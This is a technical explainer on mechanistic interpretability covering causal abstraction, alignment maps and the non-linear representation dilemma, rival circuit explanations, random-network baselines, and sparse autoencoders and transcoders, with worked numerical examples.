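h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

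k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

(The paper prints the last two weights without their minus signs, but the example fails if they are positive. A larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) has the minus signs.)

The first layer computes the size of the difference within each pair, using two units for each:

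p = h₁ + h₂ = |x₁ − x₂| and q = h₃ + h₄ = |x₃ − x₄|

The rest of the network computes

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

When the objects match in one pair and differ in the other, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Otherwise y is 0. We can therefore translate y = 0 as C = 1, and y = 0.01 as C = 0. B₁ corresponds to the first two units of h, and is 1 when those units are equal. B₂ corresponds to the last two units in the same way. The units of k have no counterpart in the circuit.

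The table shows an interchange intervention on B₁ and on the matching units of h.

| Run | B₁, B₂ | C in the circuit | h | y | C according to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source input (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base input, with the first pair's result from the source | 0, 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

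Each input gives 0 by itself, so the network can't have got the 1 by copying the source's answer. It combined "the first pair differs" from one run with "the second pair differs" from the other, as the circuit does.

Only 16 inputs are possible here, so one could check every such swap. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* handles three shapes, which gives 81 inputs and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. The accompanying code confirms that the network and the algorithm always agree.

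### Rotating the hidden state

A trained network rarely stores each variable in its own units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on the task with two pairs could not find groups of units that matched B₁ and B₂. They found matches only after rotating the hidden state, which means describing the same vector with a different set of axes.

A simpler example in *Causal Abstraction* shows why this helps. An algorithm has two variables, X₁ and X₂, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. A network stores them in two units with the axes rotated by 20°, so (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94) and (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34). To compute its output, the network rotates the axes back, adds the two numbers, and checks whether the sum is 2.

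Suppose we want to change X₁ from 0 to 1 in the first of these states. If we copy the first unit from the second state, we get (0.94, 0.94), which corresponds to X₁ = 0.56 and X₂ = 1.20, so we have disturbed both variables. Their sum is about 1.77, and the network outputs 0 where the algorithm outputs 1. If we instead rotate the axes back first, we can change (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then rotate them again. The units are then (1.28, 0.60), and the network outputs 1.

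The translation between units and variables is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible, so that researchers can translate a hidden state, swap one variable and translate the result back. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that researchers use such maps in language models because information there often lies along overlapping directions instead of in particular neurons.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. Researchers choose a layer, decide how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable, and start with an arbitrary rotation R. For a base and a source input, they replace the base's hidden state with

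h′ = R⁻¹(the variable's coordinates from R·h_source, and all other coordinates from R·h_base)

They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, which gives a target answer y\*. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

−Σ log p(y\* | base input, swap)

where p is the probability the network gives to the target and the sum runs over many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed. If a variable has only one coordinate, the swap is the same patch along a single direction that Makelov and colleagues studied.

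Finally, the researchers try new swaps and measure the fraction in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's, called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%. If the base and source were always the same input, no swap would change anything, and IIA would only measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

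*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the algorithm. But gradient descent has adjusted the map to produce exactly the answers that IIA counts as correct, so the high score may be partly due to the map. Researchers can limit this effect by restricting what the search can learn. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a search that learns only one direction for each layer and sentence position and tests it on 100 new sentence pairs.

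### A map that does the computing

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that shows what can happen with other maps. It has two intermediate variables:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs

The output C is a copy of D₂ and does not use D₁. This circuit never separately computes whether the second pair matches. But we can reversibly translate its variables into those of the first circuit by setting B₁ = D₁, and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise.

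For the same base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), the second circuit computes D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which translates to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. If we change B₁ to 0 and translate back, we get D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The output becomes 1, as the first circuit predicts. The two circuits also agree on all other swaps. But here the translation itself compared B₁ and B₂ and wrote the new answer into D₂.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map of this kind almost always exists. Their theorem has five assumptions:

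- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some hidden state that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For any such network and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an alignment map under which the two agree on every interchange intervention.

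The assumptions are fairly mild. Pimentel and colleagues relied on the second in their argument about the information in BERT's hidden states, and Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1 if one ignores rounding. The third can fail because some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, starting with the hidden states that ordinary runs produce. There are only countably many of these states, while the real numbers are uncountable, so the proof can give each state new coordinates whose values are all unique to that state. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole hidden state, and therefore the input, which is enough to calculate any variable of any algorithm.

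The next step handles swaps, which usually mix coordinates from different runs into a combination that no ordinary run produces. This combination still determines the algorithm's answer. The map must turn it back into a hidden state that leads the network to the same answer. Infinitely many hidden states lead to that answer, and the proof picks one that it has not already used.

The resulting map is like an enormous lookup table. For each possible swap, it lists a hidden state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The table can be built even for an algorithm whose steps are unrelated to the network's own, because the network only has to compute the answer from the hidden state.

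The proof does not work if the map has to be linear, like a rotation. But a linear search may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

Researchers disagree about how often the problem arises. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks with "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position in a sequence, but they know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong, and cite a study in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about the word "linear", since Geiger and colleagues count features from the same study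 as linear because they allow a linear feature to occupy several dimensions.

### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps with DAS. They compared three types of map: sets of individual neurons, rotations, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks.

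The first network had three layers of 16 units and was trained on the task with two pairs until it was more than 99% accurate. With a rotation, IIA for the obvious algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that B₁ and B₂ are no longer clearly present there. With a non-linear map, however, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

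No map aligned the network well with the algorithm that stores an exact copy of the first object and does all the comparing in one final step. Interchange intervention accuracy stayed near 50%. The network kept the necessary information, because 1.28 million different inputs gave 1.28 million different hidden states. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 swaps with over 99% accuracy, but it never got above 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. The map guaranteed by the theorem was probably too complicated for the reversible network to learn. Geiger and colleagues write as if this failure applied to the theorem's maps in general, but the other algorithms were easy to align.

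The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and texts like the one about Mary, John and the milk. In one text, Juana and Kristi find a mango. The text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

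Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, even though they had random weights and could not identify the right name on their own. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' hidden states become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

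The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't predict this result. The lookup table suggests an explanation. A swap between two sentences usually creates a hidden state that no sentence produces, and the map can turn that state into one that leads to the right name. IIA counts only the answers after swaps, so the model's poor answers in ordinary runs don't lower the score.

The complexity of the map needed for a high score was more informative than the best score. The 410-million-parameter model starts to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Rotations came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Training evidently arranges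 the information so that it can be recovered with a simple map.

Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust linear maps, though they can't formally justify the preference. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. Researchers never settled the similar question of how powerful a probe should be.

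### Rocks, walls and representation

Philosophers had already discovered this problem while arguing about whether the mind is a computer. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B and A, and a rock passes through three slightly different physical states in three seconds. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the automaton.

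David Chalmers replied that implementing a computation requires stricter conditions. The computation's states have separate parts, each of which must correspond to a part of the object, and the object must also be such that it would have behaved correctly in situations that did not occur. The labels on the rock don't determine what it would have done from a different starting state. Causal abstraction is similarly strict because it tests each variable with interventions. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, since it meets these conditions and still matches a network to every algorithm for its task.

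One possible defence is to accept only maps whose variables the network really *represents*. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a model's hidden states represent some property of its input:

- Information: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
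- Misrepresentation: a hidden state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The last condition allows representations to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT's hidden states can represent a noun as a verb. Harding describes the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, but does not claim they are necessary and sufficient.

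The conditions exclude some of the strange cases. An untrained Pythia model carries the information but doesn't perform the task, so it can't be using the information for that task. The conditions are less helpful with a trained network, whose hidden states also carry the information. If researchers test for use by making swaps through a complex map, the answers will change just as the algorithm predicts.

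The possibility of misrepresentation doesn't settle the matter either. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the first circuit except for one pair of different objects, which puts it in the state it normally enters for matching objects, so it gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair as matching, but that requires preferring the first circuit to a more complex algorithm that is more accurate. An algorithm that includes the exception in its rule for B₂ fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the state is not a mistake.

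Some writers doubt that the third condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, questions whether a language model can be wrong by its own standards if it is predicting the next token well. Harding responds by judging errors against a specified task, but choosing a different task could change which states count as errors.

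### Can prediction rescue the idea?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, however complex the map. The claim has content because someone who had the map could control the network by setting the algorithm's variables one at a time, which would be impossible with the rock. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good *explanation*.

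According to them, people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as to explain the behaviour they have already recorded. Often they can't say exactly which inputs the task covers. Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she uses the first circuit. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails, we would conclude that she had not learned the general relation "same".

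A complex map fitted to a fixed set of inputs has no entry for arrows, so there is no reason to expect it to work on them. If the variables are "native" to the way the system works, new inputs should set those variables correctly without any change to the map. On this view, linear maps deserve some trust because later layers can easily read linear encodings, though Geiger and colleagues expect that researchers will need other kinds of map too.

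The reply works well against untrained models. Sutter and colleagues had already run a suitable test. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but used names that also appeared in the training sentences. When the researchers used entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so the perfect scores from untrained models had evidently depended on the particular names. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and a rotation did reasonably well.

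The reply works less well when the network is trained and the question is which algorithm it uses. A non-linear map passed the test with new names, so passing that test does not single out simple maps. Correct predictions are also weak evidence, because any algorithm that solves a task will predict most of the answers of any network that is good at it, whatever happens inside. The two circuits for comparing pairs, for instance, make the same predictions for every ordinary input. Useful evidence has to come from predictions that do not follow merely from the network being good at the task, such as which new inputs will cause errors.

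In a study cited by Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then predicted how the models would do on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The models tended to be right when their hidden states showed that they had matched the new question to the algorithm they already used. The hidden states therefore helped predict when a model would succeed, which goes beyond checking that the algorithm gives correct answers.

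Restricting the maps can also help to choose between algorithms. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on a task with three pairs of objects. If a, b and c stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", the correct answer is

(a and b) or (b and c)

which is logically equivalent to

b and (a or c)

An algorithm based on the first formula computes "a and b" and "b and c" as intermediate steps, while one based on the second computes "b" and "a or c". The two algorithms always give the same answer. When the map was a rotation, the second algorithm had the higher IIA, and the first algorithm's IIA fell to nearly 50% in later layers. This is evidence that the network is organised more like the second algorithm, provided that it encodes its intermediate variables linearly. If it might encode them differently, the low score could mean that a rotation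 was the wrong kind of map.

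## Several explanations can fit the same network

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out the lookup tables that can match a network to any algorithm for its task, but more than one explanation may still fit. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. If y = (a + b)x, for example, measurements of x and y can determine a + b, but no amount of data can determine a and b separately. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard.

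### Two routes to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1 and copies it to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals the input. To test a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to 0 and compare the output with the full network's.

The last three rows of the table also set A or B to a chosen value. If a circuit leaves that unit out, setting it has no effect because the unit stays at 0.

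| Run | Full network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits fit the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring smaller circuits leaves two candidates. This preference can't separate them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. The interventions rule out both, since only the circuit with both units predicts every result. Adding tests can eliminate explanations that fit perfectly but can't add new ones.

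### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations pass the usual tests in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers on logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then searched for explanations in both directions that researchers use.

The first search went from circuit to algorithm. They listed the possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those with an error of zero, where

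circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the network agree / all inputs)

Next they tried to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. They chose a threshold and labelled activations above it 1 and those below it 0. Then they checked that some gate always produced the neuron's label from the labels of its input neurons.

The second search went from algorithm to circuit, starting with a formula for XOR. It tested every possible assignment of the formula's intermediate steps to groups of neurons and kept those with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

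In one network with three neurons in each hidden layer, the first search found 85 perfect circuits. These had an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each formula.

In another network of the same size, one perfect circuit has 24 interpretations. The activation of one first-layer neuron is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is between the two lower levels, and "neither" if it is between the two higher levels. A second neuron in that layer has the same three levels. In 12 of the interpretations, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other 12 the roles are reversed.

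When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four functions. A language model learns far more than four tasks, so it may have fewer rival explanations than these counts suggest, but the experiments can't establish that. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

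### Real conflicts and harmless ones

Two different explanations can both be true if they describe the same process at different levels. For example, one might be "the model makes the verb agree with the subject" and the other "an attention head copies the plural from 'keys' to 'cabinet'". Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. They count two of these explanations as incompatible if the algorithms differ or if the same algorithm is placed in different neurons.

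Some of the remaining differences are harmless, so the counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. For the network with the 24 interpretations, the second search tried 56 formulas and four passed. In one, the output is 1 when "not both" and "at least one" are true. In another, the output is 1 unless "both" or "neither" is true. These two formulas use the same neurons and only exchange the labels 0 and 1, so they make the same prediction for every intervention.

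Some of the 24 interpretations also contradict each other. Suppose we run that network on (0, 1), where its output is 1, but give the first neuron the activation it has for (0, 0). If the neuron computes "not both", its label is 1 for both inputs, so the output should stay 1. If it computes "neither", its label changes from 0 to 1, so the output should become 0. At most one of these predictions can be right. Both interpretations passed because the first search never makes such swaps. The second search does, and it still found several explanations.

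### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that had only 96 in common. Each circuit chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero.

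They conclude that the model contains several mechanisms that support the task during normal operation, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although the rest of the model still contained 93% of the second circuit. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the connections outside both circuits interfere. The experiment shows that very different parts of GPT-2 can do the task in isolation, but not that the intact model has two independent ways of doing it.

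The explanation also depends on the choice of method. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about GPT-2 on this task. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the computation is spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of analyses. Early layers contributed most in about 48% of the circuits and late layers in 44%.

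Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, since most of the "early" circuits were large and most of the "late" ones were small. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain real information about the model, but an analyst who reported just one could easily mislead readers.

Rival explanations may be less common when a model is confident. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

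He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

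### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits can all produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes a statistical test:

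1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained network.
2. Create B networks with the same design but random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each of them, including any training of probes or maps, and record the score.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

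Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on random versions of it is a harder test than comparing them with random guessing. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the harder test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the embeddings and a probe can recover it even after random layers have transformed them.

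Researchers can choose other baselines to answer other questions. In one experiment, probes learned to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of a small Pythia model. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model clearly outperformed the random networks in its last layers, but most of what the probe found there was already available in the embeddings.

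The perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained with non-linear maps would also have failed the test, because their untrained models all scored 100%, which would give a p of 1.

Passing the test shows only that an explanation fits the trained network better than it would fit a random one. Several rival explanations may pass, and some may be wrong about what the network does. In a control experiment by Yavuz, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. The model needed the chosen neurons, which is consistent with their holding knowledge about capitals. But replacing their activations with those from *other* capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. There was therefore no sign that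 the neurons carried information about a particular city.

### Prediction, control and further tests

One reply is that researchers don't need a single explanation and can accept any that lets them predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe different underlying entities but predict the same results.

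The comparison works for formulas that differ only in their labels, but not for the network with two copies of its input. Someone who accepts the circuit with only A will predict every ordinary output correctly, but will fail to block the signal by switching A off. Researchers who use explanations for prediction and control therefore also need to say which inputs and interventions an explanation should cover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a practical view of explanations too, and recommends stating this in advance and reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

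People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm will want further interventions to find it. In the network with two copies, setting each unit separately is enough. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations, and a backup route may be active only on certain inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would have exposed the flaw in the circuit with only A. They doubt that simplicity can serve as the criterion instead, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra unit.

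### What acceptable explanations have in common

Researchers could also keep only what all the acceptable explanations have in common. The 24 interpretations of one small circuit differ on which of two neurons computes "not both" and which computes "neither", but in all of them each neuron computes one of these functions, which is still informative.

The result for GPT-2 is less clear. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches, and the circuits they found had only 11 connections in common, out of more than 7,000 that appeared in at least one circuit. Yet with those 11 connections alone, the model chose the right name over 90% of the time. With just three of them, which form a path from the embeddings through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

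Chen and colleagues deny that this path is essential. When they divided the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each group that did not use the path. But each group is an easier task, because the correct name is always in the same position and a circuit could succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second. On the full task, they found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time without the path. In the intact model, cutting any one of the path's three connections had little effect, but cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

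A shared part may also be too general to explain much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were similar across examples of a task but not specific to that task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the stable part of an explanation may be the algorithm rather than the components. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Researchers looking for shared algorithms need a way to tell whether two networks use the same one.

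Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether explanations of two models are equivalent without describing the algorithm. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample some by altering parts of each model outside its circuit, which should produce variants with the same algorithm. Then they check whether a variant's hidden states are closer to those of another variant of the same model than to those of a variant of the other model. Two sets of hidden states are close if a linear map can translate accurately between them.

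Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If the variant of the same model is closer s times in n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If both models use the same algorithm, the variant of the same model should be closer about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is near 1. If they use different algorithms, that variant should be closer almost every time, so s/n is near 2 and the score is near 0.

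Sun and Toneva first tested the method on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

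For the sentences about Mary and John, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times larger. However, two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a possible reason.

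Sun and Toneva's proofs connect the similarity of hidden states to the equivalence of explanations, but the connection weakens as explanations become more abstract. At the extreme, every successful network implements the explanation "the model gives the right answers", whatever its hidden states look like. The method also depends on knowing the circuit, because researchers have to decide which parts they can safely alter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva used circuits others had already found. If a model has several acceptable circuits, choosing a different one could change the variants and therefore the score.

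## Splitting hidden states into features

Before researchers can look for a circuit, they have to decide what its parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated, so an active neuron could mean any of them. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces this observation to research on image networks. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that individual neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Geva and colleagues later found that neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

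The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. Pythia-1b's hidden states have room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another. But the cosine similarity of two random directions in that space typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so the space can hold far more directions if they can overlap slightly.

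Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. In the earlier example of a network with its axes rotated by 20°, both units respond to both variables, but a rotation can separate the variables. With superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own position, because there are more features than positions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose an invented model has hidden states of only two numbers but keeps track of three topics. It gives them directions 120° apart:

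music: d₁ = (1, 0)

cooking: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

law: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither number corresponds to a topic. The first is positive for music and negative for both cooking and law.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three topics. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from them:

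f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is usually much longer than h. Researchers train the autoencoder on a large number of hidden states to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose training has found the three directions. Then the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are d₁, d₂ and d₃. If the biases are zero, the strength of feature i is ReLU(d_i·h).

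| Topics in the text | Hidden state | Before ReLU | Feature strengths | Rebuilt hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Law | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Music and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

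When a text has one topic, the overlap between directions gives the other two features a value of −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the autoencoder identifies the topic and rebuilds the hidden state exactly. When a text is about both music and cooking, both features come out at half their true strength. When all three topics are present, their directions cancel, and the hidden state is the same as for a text about none of them. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

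If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for each text with one topic, all of it from the penalty. For the text about music and cooking, it is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The penalty also slightly distorts the feature strengths. For the text about music, a strength of 0.95 would give a lower loss than the correct value of 1, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

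In a real model, nobody knows the directions or even how many there are. Researchers choose the number of features and train the autoencoder. They then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or have another language model do the labelling. These labels carry the risks that Bolukbasi and colleagues found when they labelled neurons.

### Tracing a prompt through a substitute network

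A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state but doesn't explain how the model computes the next one. A transcoder has the same design, but researchers train it to imitate an MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output:

TC(h) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

A feature's encoder weights indicate what activates it, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore trace how one feature affects another, which is difficult with a dense MLP.

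Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features lead to one another and finally to the next word. Their features could write to several later layers, but the method is easier to follow with one transcoder for each MLP:

1. Run the original model on a prompt and record its attention weights and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoders, and keep the attention weights fixed at their recorded values.
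3. Add an error term, e = MLP(h) − TC(h), at every layer and token, so that the substitute network gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature and each error term contributes to every later feature and to the output.

Suppose feature s has strength f_s and decoder direction d_s, and a later feature t at the same token has encoder weights w_t. The direct contribution of s to t is then

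f_s × (d_s · w_t)

If an attention head carries the information to another token, the calculation also includes the head's matrices and its recorded attention weight. All these steps are linear once the attention weights are fixed, so the contributions add up.

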